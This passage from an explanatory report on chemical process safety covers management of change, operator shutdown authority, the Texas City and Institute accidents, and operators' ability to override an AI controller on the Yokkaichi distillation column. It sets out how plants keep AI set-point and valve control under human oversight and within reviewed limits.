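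For emergencies, the procedures must state the conditions that require a shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. The operator therefore has a duty to shut down once a stated condition occurs. This requirement is less clear about an operator who is worried when no listed condition has occurred.

The rule also requires *management of change*, a formal review before a plant alters its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. The review must cover the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and health, any new procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The plant must inform and train employees whose work the change affects before restarting the process. Only a "replacement in kind", one that satisfies the original design specification, is exempt.

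### Three tiers of authority

A plant could not run if every new set point needed this review. OSHA's appendix therefore gives operators flexibility to maintain safe operation within the established limits, and calls for a written management-of-change procedure for any operation outside them. Under the appendix, a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex change may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

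Plants can build three tiers of authority from this. Operators change set points within the permitted range on their own. A supervisor or engineer with the right authorisation can use a checklist to approve a small, temporary departure from that range. Larger or permanent departures go to a formal review. A plant can speed up approvals in the middle tier by doing the analysis in advance. For example, a review might establish that a supervisor may allow 262 °C for up to four hours while the plant changes products.

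A second set of limits protects the equipment from slow damage. The American Petroleum Institute (API) calls them *integrity operating windows* in its recommended practice API RP 584. Engineers set limits on temperature, pressure, composition and other variables according to how quickly the equipment would deteriorate beyond them. At a *critical* limit, operators have to act at once. Beyond a *standard* limit, damage builds up more slowly, so operators have a set period to correct the process, and engineers need to know that the limit was exceeded. *Informational* limits help engineers follow slower trends and usually require no action from operators.

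On the example reactor, the plant might set a critical limit at 265 °C and a standard limit at 260 °C for no more than 24 hours. Staff respond according to these levels when a measurement crosses a limit, while management of change determines who may move the limit. A plant needs both because an operator can exceed a limit without asking to.

An AI optimiser can stay within a reactor's operating window and still keep the metal hot for far longer than the engineers may have assumed. An operator might run the reactor anywhere between 245 and 258 °C over a month, but if a hotter reactor is more profitable, an optimiser will hold it at 259.9 °C, just below the limit, for as long as it can. Before the AI starts, the engineers should check that the window is safe for continuous operation at its edge.

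The engineers also need to know what the equipment is made of. According to another API practice, quoted in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015), steel parts low in silicon may corrode 2 to 10 times faster than adjacent parts in hot, sulphur-bearing oil. So a temperature that is acceptable for most of a pipe can be too high for one short section.

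### Three requests on the example reactor

The table shows how much time each set point would leave if the coolant pump failed and the temperature rose by 2 °C a minute, as in the earlier example.

| Set point | Time to the alarm at 265 °C | Time to the trip at 275 °C | Who may approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252 °C | 6.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes | The operator alone |
| 258 °C | 3.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes | No one; an approved AI may write it |
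| 263 °C | 1 minute | 6 minutes | An authorised engineer, by checklist |
| 270 °C | Already above it | 2.5 minutes | Formal review only |

When the AI writes a set point of 258 °C and the operator wants 252 °C, the operator switches the controller from remote cascade to automatic and enters 252 °C, without needing anyone's permission. Both values are within the range the plant has already approved, and the lower one gives the operator three more minutes before the alarm. The AI may be right that 258 °C earns more, but a disagreement about profit can wait until the next day. The operator should log the reason for the change. The AI should stay disconnected from the loop until the operator reconnects it, because otherwise it could write 258 °C again a minute later and undo the operator's decision.

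The operator asks for 263 °C, perhaps because the laboratory has reported that the product is too thick and a hotter reactor would thin it. The DCS should refuse the value, and the operator should call the supervisor. The supervisor's verbal approval is not enough, because 263 °C is outside the limits the plant has reviewed. An authorised engineer could approve it by checklist with a fixed end time, provided the effect is minor and well understood.

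Here the engineer should probably refuse. At 263 °C an ordinary swing of two degrees would set off the alarm, and operators who hear an alarm several times a shift soon stop treating it as a warning. The engineer could offer 260 °C and look for another way to thin the product.

The operator could also reach 263 °C by switching to manual, where set-point limits do not apply, and closing the coolant valve a little. The procedure therefore needs to limit the reactor's temperature as well as the set point the operator may enter.

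If an engineer wants to widen the range to 270 °C because the AI predicts it would be profitable, the change still needs a management of change review. OSHA's appendix lists changes in operating conditions "to improve yield or quality" among those that require one. Expected profit is also a weak technical basis for the change. If the AI learned from data between 240 and 260 °C, its profit estimate for 270 °C is an extrapolation.

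The bigger problem is the alarm. A reactor running at 270 °C would always be above the current alarm point, so the plant would have to raise that point to perhaps 272 °C. The operator would then have a minute and a half before the trip instead of five minutes, which is too little time to start a pump and see whether it has worked. The plant cannot raise the trip point to compensate, because the reactor still needs the ten-degree margin above it. The alarm would therefore add almost no protection, and without the alarm the reactor only just meets the company's accident target.

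The review should reject 270 °C with the present equipment. The engineer could return with a spare pump that starts automatically and a study of how the vessel would age at the higher temperature. If the plant then approves a trial, the trial needs an end date. OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless they are controlled. Until the plant has approved the new range and trained the operators, the DCS should limit the AI to 260 °C.

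### California's rule after the Richmond fire

On 6 August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, discovered a small leak in a pipe on the crude unit. The unit kept running while people removed insulation from the pipe, which then ruptured. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015) that the fire endangered 19 workers and led more than 15,000 residents to seek medical attention. The board found that Chevron should have shut the unit down as soon as workers detected the leak, according to *Chevron could have prevented Richmond refinery accident* in the trade magazine ISHN.

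California responded with a separate rule for refineries, which took effect in October 2017. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* gives every employee, including contractors' employees, the authority to refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit. The qualified operator in charge may order a partial or complete shutdown "based on a process safety hazard". The employer must document the recommendations and the shutdowns.

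This rule goes further than the federal one because it lets operators shut down a unit over a hazard they recognise, whether or not that hazard appears on a list of shutdown conditions. It defines a qualified operator as a person who has completed the required training, so a refinery cannot assign this authority to software. If an AI calculates that the unit can safely continue, the operator can still shut it down.

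The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had recommended that workers and their representatives be able to stop work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened. California adopted a weaker rule, under which an employee can recommend a shutdown but the operator in charge must agree to it.

### Whether people use the authority under pressure

Chevron already had a policy, broader than California's later rule, that gave any individual the authority to stop unsafe work. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, some of the people at the leak were uncomfortable and recommended a shutdown, but they left the decision to the managers present, and nobody formally invoked the policy. One employee had suggested stopping to reconsider the job and was told it was an emergency. The employee told investigators, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping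 the job myself."

Chevron's workers had used the same policy successfully for other hazards, such as missing protective equipment or bad weather. Stopping a refinery unit is harder because it costs far more and the worker may have to contradict a supervisor in front of a group that seems to agree. The CSB had described the same weakness after a fatal fire in 1999 at the Tosco Avon refinery, also in California. The CSB also cites a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who said they intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. That survey concerned colleagues' behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence of how often operators would shut down a unit.

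People can fail to act even without production pressure. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. They had full authority to press it and nothing to lose by doing so.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommends that procedures list the conditions for a shutdown in advance, so that the people at the scene only have to determine whether one of them has occurred. Chevron has since written such a protocol for leaks. The CSB made a similar recommendation after a heater tube ruptured at a renewable fuels plant in Martinez, California, in 2023 and seriously burned an employee. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* calls for alarms at the heater's safe limits, each with a predetermined response such as shutting the heater down remotely.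 The response must also specify when to stop troubleshooting and move people away.

Operators still need the general authority for cases that nobody foresaw, but it works best as a supplement to the list.

Whether the law should state this authority at all is now in dispute. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added rights similar to California's to its own accident-prevention rule, for plants subject to the strictest requirements. EPA (2026) proposes to remove them, arguing that existing procedures already assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators and that the addition caused confusion without any demonstrable safety benefit. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposes the removal in *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, as do labour unions. In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA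 Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

The Richmond case partly supports each side. A written right did not lead to a shutdown of the unit, so repeating it in a federal rule may change little on its own. But the older federal procedures did not lead to a shutdown either, and they lack the employee's right to recommend one. California has the longest experience with these rights, but the available evidence does not isolate their effect. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Proposed Action* reports significant improvements in refinery safety under the 2017 rule as a whole, but also a continuing high rate of disruptions that led to fires, injuries or excess emissions.

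An AI could add to the pressure on operators. If the screen shows what each override costs per hour, or managers rank shifts by how long they leave the AI running, an operator will hesitate to enter 252 °C even though the rules allow it. Plants can also apply the CSB's remedy to overrides. For example, the reactor's procedure might require the operator to disconnect the AI whenever the coolant flow reading fails, so that an operator who does so is following an instruction and doesn't have to defend a personal decision.

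### When handing a task to AI is a change

Gary Rathwell, the engineer who recalled the polyethylene reactor, argues that a plant should document which tasks belong to people and which to automation, a boundary he calls the "line of automation". In PERA's *Risks of AI Interfaces in Process Plants*, he writes that any shift in this line after startup must go through management of change. He reasons that operators know their existing controls well, but an AI may behave in unfamiliar or even unpredictable ways, and an operator who does not understand what it is doing is no longer in control.

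This is an opinion piece, but the federal rule supports most of it. The rule covers changes to technology and procedures, and under OSHA's appendix, revisions to computer programs are equipment changes, so installing an AI that writes set points is a change on any sensible reading.

The harder case is a plant that already has advisory AI and wants to let the same program write its values directly. An engineer might only have to add remote cascade to the controller's list of permitted modes. The software stays the same, but nobody approves each value any more. Rathwell's argument is most useful here, because a review that looked only for new software or equipment would miss the change.

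There is also a good case for exempting routine adjustments from review, because no team could review a new value every minute. People would soon sign even a weekly form for small tuning changes without reading it. Operators may already move set points inside the permitted range without review, and a set point of 255 °C has the same effect on the reactor regardless of who or what entered it.

Both arguments can be right if the plant reviews the boundaries in advance and leaves the AI free inside them. A reasonable division would be:

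| Change | Review |
|---|---|
| A new set point inside the permitted range | None, but the DCS logs it |
| New PID tuning inside bounds that engineers have tested | None, but the DCS logs it |
| A retrained model with the same inputs, loops and limits | Checklist, after a test on recorded upsets |
| A move from advisory to closed-loop AI, a new loop or a wider range | Formal review |

The retraining row is the most debatable. A vendor could call a retrained model a replacement in kind because it meets the same specification, but that holds only if the specification covers everything about the model that could cause harm. A specification that requires the model to write values between 240 and 260 °C would also admit one that swings between the two every few minutes. The plant should therefore test each new version and prevent the vendor from installing one remotely without the plant's approval.

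Exempting set points also makes sense only if a separate range for each one is enough. An AI that controls the reactor's temperature, feed rate and pressure could push all three to the edge of their ranges at once, a combination that operators may never have tried and engineers may never have studied. The first review needs to examine such combinations, and the DCS may need a joint limit, such as a lower maximum temperature at high feed rates.

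California's present rule is stricter about installing an AI than about most later adjustments. Introducing new process equipment is a "major change" under the rule, and the definition of process equipment includes process control, so installing an AI controller arguably qualifies. If it does, the refinery would have to analyse the human factors, including the operator's interface, and look for ways to reduce the hazards.

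Proposed amendments, which settle lawsuits by an oil industry association, would narrow the definition of a major change so that new equipment would count only if it led to operation outside the established safe limits. A refinery could then use ordinary management of change to install an AI that works between 240 and 260 °C. Even the request for 270 °C might avoid the stricter analysis because it is below 285 °C, although operating at 270 °C would leave the operator almost no time to respond. The California Department of Industrial Relations held a hearing on the amendments in January 2026 but had not listed an effective date by July.

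California also requires a separate assessment before a refinery cuts staffing or increases employees' responsibilities by 15% or more, if the change lasts over 90 days and affects areas such as operations or maintenance. A refinery that put twenty control loops under AI control and kept the same operators would not trigger this requirement unless it later asked each operator to watch a second unit because the AI had made the first one easy to run. By then the operators may have gone months with little practice running those loops themselves, so the refinery should assess their workload and skills when it first installs the AI.

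## Two accidents under manual control: Texas City 2005 and Institute 2008

Operators who rarely run a unit by hand may have to do so during a start-up or an upset, when the work is hardest. Two American start-ups that ended in explosions show what can go wrong, though neither involved AI. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, operators ran a level controller in manual, as operators ordinarily have the authority to do, on a tower that had no high-level trip. At Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, operators bypassed an interlock, which they should not have had the authority to do.

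### How the Texas City tower overfilled

On 23 March 2005, BP was restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower split a flammable hydrocarbon mixture called raffinate into light and heavy parts. Feed entered near the middle, and the heavy part left at the bottom through a valve that a level controller normally adjusted. A furnace heated the liquid that circulated from the bottom. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet.

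The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the start-up from control-system data. The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. A high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., at a reading of 72%. A second alarm, on a separate switch, should have sounded at about 78% but did not. The night operator stopped filling at a reading of 99%, or about nine feet, but the actual level was about 13 feet. The logbook entry for the day shift read, "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with."

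The day board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, restarted the feed at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. He believed he had instructions not to send heavy raffinate to storage, but colleagues outside thought the instruction was about light raffinate.

| Time | Level reading | Actual level | What the operators were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 a.m. | 97% (8.9 feet) | About 13 feet | Restarting the feed |
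| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.7 feet) | 67 feet | Lighting two more furnace burners |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet | Increasing the furnace fuel |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8.0 feet) | 140 feet | Cutting the fuel and starting to open the outlet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet | Draining the tower faster than it filled |

The level transmitter's reading fell while the liquid level in the tower rose. The CSB found that the transmitter was incorrectly calibrated. It also worked by measuring the buoyant force on a submerged body. Once liquid covers the body completely, that force depends only on the liquid's density, which drops as the liquid warms. The operator thought the slowly falling reading was normal because he expected the level to fall as the tower heated up.

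At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down to the relief valves, 148 feet below. The weight of the liquid opened the valves, and it flowed into an old drum and vent stack with no flare. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and the vapor exploded at 1:20 p.m., killing 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injuring 180 people.

### Why the operators departed from the procedure

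The written procedure called for a level reading of 50%, with the level controller in automatic, and limited heating to 50°F an hour, up to 275°F. The operators filled the tower to 99%, kept the outlet valve in manual, and heated at 73°F an hour to as much as 307°F. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), BP's final report named the failure to follow procedures as a critical factor.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined computer records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the one that ended in the accident. The tower's liquid level went above the transmitter's range in 15 of them, and operators frequently ran the outlet valve in manual. They had learned to do both to keep the level from falling too low. In automatic, the level swung widely during start-ups. If it fell too low, the furnace lost its flow and a trip shut it down to protect its tubes, which ended the start-up. A high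 level triggered no trip. Over the 19 start-ups, the tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm and only about five hours below its low-level alarm.

Automatic control would probably have prevented this accident, despite the faulty transmitter. The reading stayed at 78% or above until minutes before the tower overflowed, so a controller with a set point of 50% would have kept opening the outlet valve all morning. This doesn't mean BP should have banned manual control, because the operators were compensating for a loop that worked badly during start-ups, and management had not investigated any of the earlier episodes. A plant that wants operators to leave a loop in automatic, or under an AI, has to make sure the loop also works during start-ups.

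Supervisors also knew before the start-up that the transmitter needed repair, but postponed the work. One supervisor told technicians to stop checking alarms because there was no time, then initialled the checks as complete. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* concluded that BP should not have started the tower with a faulty level indicator, level alarm and control valve.

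The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was running three units alone. BP estimated that those units took 10.5 hours of work per shift even when they ran steadily. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency.

### What each safeguard would have changed at Texas City

The control system showed the flow into the tower and the flow out on separate screens and did not calculate a total. A better display would have put the two flows side by side. At 10:10 a.m. the readings were 20,000 barrels a day in and 4,100 out. The outflow reading was false, because the valve was closed and probably nothing was leaving, but even these two readings showed that the tower was filling quickly. HSE had already recommended overview screens with material balances after a 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where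 operators had also pumped liquid into a tower for hours while its outlet was shut.

The display alone might not have been enough, because the operator already knew that the outlet valve was closed. He thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range. Better training could have corrected that belief. BP had not taught its board operators the hazards of overfilling a tower or the importance of calculating a material balance. The site's training department had asked for simulators since 2000 but had not received them, and its budget fell by half between 1998 and 2004. A trained operator would have understood what the two flows meant but would still have had to find them on separate screens after working for a month without a day off.

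A narrower permitted range for the level set point would have had no effect, because the valve was in manual. The tower needed a limit on the level itself, and BP's documented operating limits did not include one. A rule to stop the feed at a reading of 72% would have prevented the accident even with the faulty transmitter, because the reading was above 72% from the night shift onwards. The 72% alarm was active all morning, but it had gone off in so many start-ups that operators expected it. An interlock in the DCS could have enforced the rule in both manual and automatic by closing the feed valve at a high reading or whenever the outlet had been shut for more than a few minutes.

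*An independent trip* on high level would have cut the feed and the furnace whatever the operator believed, but only if its sensor worked. The second alarm had its own switch, separate from the transmitter, and a trip wired to that switch would have failed with it. A trip at the top of the transmitter's range would also have acted in 15 of the 19 start-ups, and managers might well have had it bypassed by the third unless BP had first fixed the swings in level. The trip is still the strongest of these safeguards, but it depends on level control good enough that the trip rarely has to act.

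### Whether an AI could have caught the overfilling

Neve claims that a modern AI model monitoring material balances in real time could have detected the difference between the level reading and the tower's actual contents, "preventing the disaster at minimal cost". Neve cites no test of this, but the figures from the investigation allow a rough check.

The tower held 154,800 gallons over 170 feet, or about 910 gallons per foot. A feed of 20,000 barrels a day is 583 gallons a minute, which raises the level by 0.64 feet a minute. Over the 85 minutes from 9:51 to 11:16 a.m., that adds 54 feet to the initial 13, giving 67 feet, the same level the CSB gives for 11:16.

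An AI would also have received the false outflow reading. If it had subtracted that 4,100 barrels a day, its calculated level would still have risen about 0.51 feet a minute. The calculated level would have been more than ten feet above the transmitter's reading by about 10:11 a.m., three hours before the tower overflowed.

Neve is therefore right that a program could have detected the problem, but the program would need only subtraction and multiplication. An AI might also notice that a closed valve cannot pass 4,100 barrels a day, and so identify the outflow meter as faulty too. But it might do worse than the simple calculation if it learned what was normal from BP's previous 18 start-ups. The level rose above the transmitter's range in most of them, so the AI might treat that as normal.

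A material balance would also have been misleading in the last minutes. After 1:02 p.m. more liquid was leaving than entering, so the calculated contents would have fallen. But the real level kept rising because the liquid expanded as it heated. An accurate warning would have needed a heat balance as well, and Neve proposes combining the two.

Even if the AI had detected the problem, preventing the disaster would have required the operator to believe it and know what to do. The level reading, the silent second alarm and his own experience all suggested that the level was falling. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. To determine whether the AI was right, he would have needed another working measurement, such as the pressure difference between the bottom and top of the tower.

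He would also have needed a written instruction to stop the feed and cut the furnace when the level was high, which was the right response, but there was none. The operators opened the outlet valve and reduced and finally shut off the furnace fuel, but according to control-system data they never stopped the feed. Opening the outlet would have been a reasonable response at 10:11 a.m. After 12:59 p.m., when hot liquid finally began to flow out, it was partly harmful because that liquid warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger and sped up the heating.

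An AI that displayed only "level mismatch" would have left all of this to a tired operator with three units to run. A more useful warning would show that about 9,000 gallons are unaccounted for and that the procedure requires the operator to stop the feed. The operator would need authority to do so without finding a supervisor. Stopping the feed also avoids having to find a storage tank with room.

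### How the residue treater at Institute exploded

The Institute plant made an insecticide called methomyl. The process left a flammable waste liquid containing up to about 22% methomyl. The plant destroyed most of this methomyl in a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater, then burned the remaining liquid as boiler fuel. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains that the treater relied on dilution and heat. Operators were supposed to fill it about 30% full with clean solvent, then circulate and heat the solvent before adding any waste. At the normal operating temperature of about 135 °C, methomyl broke down soon after entering the treater, and the solvent absorbed the heat released. The average methomyl concentration had to stay below about 0.5%.

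The margin was small. At that day's feed rate of 1.5 gallons a minute, ordinary waste carries about a third of a gallon of methomyl a minute into 1,350 gallons of solvent. If none of the methomyl broke down, as happens in a cold vessel, its concentration in the treater would pass 0.5% in about 20 minutes. The operating procedure warned that heating the treater at a concentration above 1.3% could cause a runaway reaction, which its own heat keeps speeding up.

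On 28 August 2008 the plant was starting up for the first time since Bayer had replaced both the treater and the unit's control system. At about 4 a.m. a board operator opened the feed valve by hand. The treater was nearly empty, and nobody had added the solvent or heated it. A wrong solvent ratio earlier in the process had also kept methomyl dissolved when it should have crystallised, so the waste contained as much as 40% methomyl. The night crew did not mention the feed at the 6 a.m. shift change. The day shift's outside operator therefore thought the treater was still empty and did not take the scheduled sample.

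At 6:14 p.m. an operator started the circulation pump, with the treater about 30% full and its contents at 60 to 65 °C. The temperature began to climb about 25 minutes later. At 10:21 p.m. the circulation stopped, and within three minutes the temperature was 141 °C and rising by more than two degrees a minute. The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The board operator suspected a blocked vent, which had been a common fault on the old treater. He sent two colleagues to check it and switched the cooling to maximum. The treater exploded at 10:33 p.m. One of the colleagues died at the scene and the other died 41 days later.

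If the explosion had sent the vessel in another direction, pieces of it could have hit the piping on a tank of highly toxic methyl isocyanate, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2011). A release of the same chemical killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

### The bypassed interlocks

Three interlocks should have kept the feed valve shut on 28 August. They required a minimum temperature, a pressure below a maximum and a working circulation flow. The board operators bypassed the temperature interlock, and the computer programmers had left the flow interlock in bypass.

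The operators bypassed the interlock habitually, a practice that began, as at Texas City, as a way around an equipment problem. The treater's heater often failed to bring the solvent up to the minimum temperature, so some operators bypassed the interlock when the solvent was about five degrees short and let the heat of the reaction warm it the rest of the way. But the bypass removed the temperature check altogether, so feed could enter a treater that was cold and almost empty as well as one at 130 °C.

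The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is inconsistent about who could bypass the safety interlocks. In describing the new control system, the CSB states that bypassing an interlock required a password, which board operators did not have. In analyzing the causes, it states that the new system's lack of password control let staff bypass the interlocks, and that this directly resulted in the explosion. Both could be true if Bayer had specified the password but not activated it before the start-up, or if someone had shared it, but the report does not establish either.

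The lesson for other plants is to test access instead of relying on the design documents. Before a start-up, an engineer can log in as a board operator and try to bypass each interlock, then repeat the test with the AI's account. IEC 61511 calls for keys or passwords on bypasses, but a password can't prevent a bypass if the password function is off.

In a 2005 hazard review, Bayer's team noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system's program and alarm settings, and that the unit had no separate safety instrumented system. The team did not recommend better access control. It decided that the treater needed no further protection because it assumed that operators would follow the procedure and that the interlocks would be active, but some operators routinely switched the interlocks off.

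### A new control system and too little training

Bayer had replaced a Honeywell control system with one from Siemens. The old system listed values in rows, and operators could change several at once from the keyboard. The new one showed a picture of the process, and operators used a mouse to change one value at a time. This made entries clearer but slower, and operating some equipment required at least three of the five process screens. Operators had asked for overview screens, but these were not ready for the start-up.

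Some units had also changed. For example, a vessel's level appeared as a total quantity instead of a percentage. Operators stuck paper conversion sheets to the console, but some were still missing on the day of the accident. One operator, describing the solvent ratio that let the excess methomyl through, told the CSB that "when we first started this process we were pretty much guessing".

The same Siemens system already ran the unit that made the pesticide Larvin, which was operated from the same control room. For that unit, Bayer had given operators four formal training sessions and practice on a simulator. Bayer decided that the methomyl unit needed no comparable programme because operators had become proficient on the Larvin unit. They received time at the new console but could decide how much of it to use. The operating procedure was an unapproved draft, more than 1,000 pages long, that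 did not cover the new controls.

At Institute, the operators knew how to use the buttons, but the methomyl process was harder to control, and the errors came from the parts that differed. A plant that adds an AI to a second unit might reason as Bayer did, and assume that operators who know how to accept, reject and disconnect the AI on one unit are ready for the next.

### What each safeguard would have changed at Institute

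A better display might have helped operators correct the solvent ratio before the waste became so concentrated. It could also have drawn attention to a treater that, for most of the 18 hours before the explosion, was receiving feed at less than half its proper temperature. But the control system already displayed the status of every safety interlock on a colour-coded sheet, and no screen could show the methomyl concentration in the waste, because the pipe had no sampling point. The best warning was in laboratory results that the operators did not review. Four samples taken upstream over two days contained too much methomyl, one of them eight times the limit.

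*Better training* would have helped mainly by changing how operators interpreted that evidence. When they opened a centrifuge and found no methomyl crystals, they concluded that the reactor had made no methomyl. The dangerous possibility was that the methomyl was still dissolved and on its way to the treater. Someone who understood the chemistry would have checked the samples before deciding. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks full training on the new controls might also have led operators to recognise the solvent problem much sooner. Training would have done less to stop them from using the bypass, because the heater would still have been too weak, which was their reason for using it.

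*A different permitted range* could have removed that reason. If engineers had reviewed the five-degree shortfall and found it safe, they could have widened the range slightly by lowering the interlock's threshold to 130 °C. Operators could then have started the treater without a bypass, and the interlock would still have kept the feed out of a cold vessel. If the review had found 130 °C unsafe, Bayer would have had to repair or replace the heater.

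An independent trip would have prevented either explosion only if it acted early. At Texas City, cutting the feed at any point during the morning would have stopped the tower from filling. At Institute, the methomyl was already in the treater by evening and needed nothing else to react, so a trip that closed the feed valve at a high temperature or pressure would have come too late. The original designers had concluded that no relief system could protect the treater if the methomyl concentration exceeded the design limit, so a larger relief valve would not have solved the problem either.

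The ESD system would therefore have had to keep the feed valve closed from the start, using its own temperature and flow sensors and a valve that board operators could not open from the DCS. At 10:25 p.m. the board operator had full manual control of the treater and sensibly turned the cooling to maximum. But the cooler could handle an average concentration of only about 0.5%, and the concentration in the treater was already far higher.

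## The Yokkaichi distillation column: AI control that operators can stop

Since early 2022, an AI has moved two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, whereas people moved the valves at Texas City and Institute. The operators who used to move the two Yokkaichi valves by hand can stop the AI. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker that was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Almost everything published about the column comes from ENEOS Materials and from Yokogawa, which supplied both the AI and the DCS.

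### Two valves every 15 minutes

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Steam supplies part of the heat, and waste heat from other processes supplies the rest. The waste heat costs almost nothing, but it varies, and rain, snow and changes in the feed also disturb the column. Swings in the liquid level hurt product quality, but using more steam to keep the level steady wastes energy.

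Engineers had tried to automate the two valves with the DCS and with advanced process control, which uses a process model to give set points to PID controllers, but neither worked well enough. In a talk reported in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes. His team chose the column for that reason and left alone the loops that conventional control already handled well.

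Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) subsidised the project. METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook on new safety technology, gives an expected saving of about 70 person-days a year. With an adjustment every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year, that is roughly one minute per adjustment, assuming eight-hour days. The AI therefore took over a short, frequent task that also kept the operators in practice.

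### Learning on a simulator

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the AI's algorithm, FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, is scored on the results and gradually favours those that score well. Trial and error on the real column could have spoiled product or upset the process, so engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and operating data. The program chose valve positions, and the simulator calculated how the column would respond. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa says there were about 30 learning trials.

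The score comes from a reward function that engineers write, which determines how the controller balances conflicting goals. If the function rewards saving steam too heavily, the controller will let the level drift in order to use more waste heat. Too much reward for a steady level will make it use steam that a good operator would have saved. In the announcement by Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, calls the design of this function the key to reinforcement learning.

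Engineers then checked the trained controller against past and live data from the real column. Yokogawa (2022) lists their questions, including what the controller did when problems occurred and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the controller's behaviour was hard to explain, the team trained it again.

Past data can support only part of this check. If the AI would have opened a valve to 60% when the operator left it at 50%, the records show only what happened at 50%. Engineers can judge whether 60% looks sensible, but they need the simulator or the real column to find out the effect of that setting.

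### Why valve positions are a stronger power

The Yokkaichi controller writes the manipulated variables, which are the two valve positions. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) explains that Yokogawa's AI runs on a separate station above the DCS and exchanges data with it through OPC, an industrial communication standard.

Setting valve positions directly gives the AI more power than writing set points, because no PID controller beneath it corrects a poor value. Limits on the valve positions would not be enough, since the level can keep rising while both valves are well inside their permitted ranges. Like the Texas City tower, the column needs a limit on the level itself, such as a rule that disconnects the AI and alerts the operator when the level gets too high or too low.

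### From typed values to closed-loop control

For the first six months, the AI only recommended valve positions, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Japanese government's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the AI at this advisory stage. Engineers limited the AI's output to the range that the equipment's safety specifications allowed.

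If the AI made a recommendation every 15 minutes, operators judged about 17,500 of them in those six months. The companies' accounts leave out what share the operators rejected and why. The share would be a good measure of how often experienced people disagreed with the AI, and the reasons would show whether it had made mistakes or only done something unfamiliar.

The next stage was closed-loop control. Rule-based limits constrained the AI, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and return to conventional DCS operation. The companies also prepared a response to AI malfunctions. Sakura summarized the principle as "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". He did not give the limits, although engineers have published the command checks for some AI-controlled cooling plants.

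In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi says the existing interlocks helped reassure operators. He says the team also checked the model against the Japanese government's guidelines on AI reliability. That check was not fully independent, because a manager from each company had sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

The Liaison Council's summary also covers an AI controller by the oil company ENEOS and the AI developer Preferred Networks, whose output goes directly to the plant. That controller's listed requirements include a warning when the process leaves the range on which engineers trained the AI. The requirements listed for the Yokkaichi controller include stable output under various conditions, but no such warning. Both lists are only examples, so the Yokkaichi system may have one. If it doesn't, a warning would be worth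 adding because it could give an operator a reason to take over before the level moved.

The project built a separate monitoring system to show the state of the process and measure the AI's effect. According to METI, the companies also envisaged a second AI that would assess both in real time. A second AI could catch errors that a tired operator misses, but if engineers trained the two AIs on the same simulator, both might be wrong about the same disturbance.

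### The results

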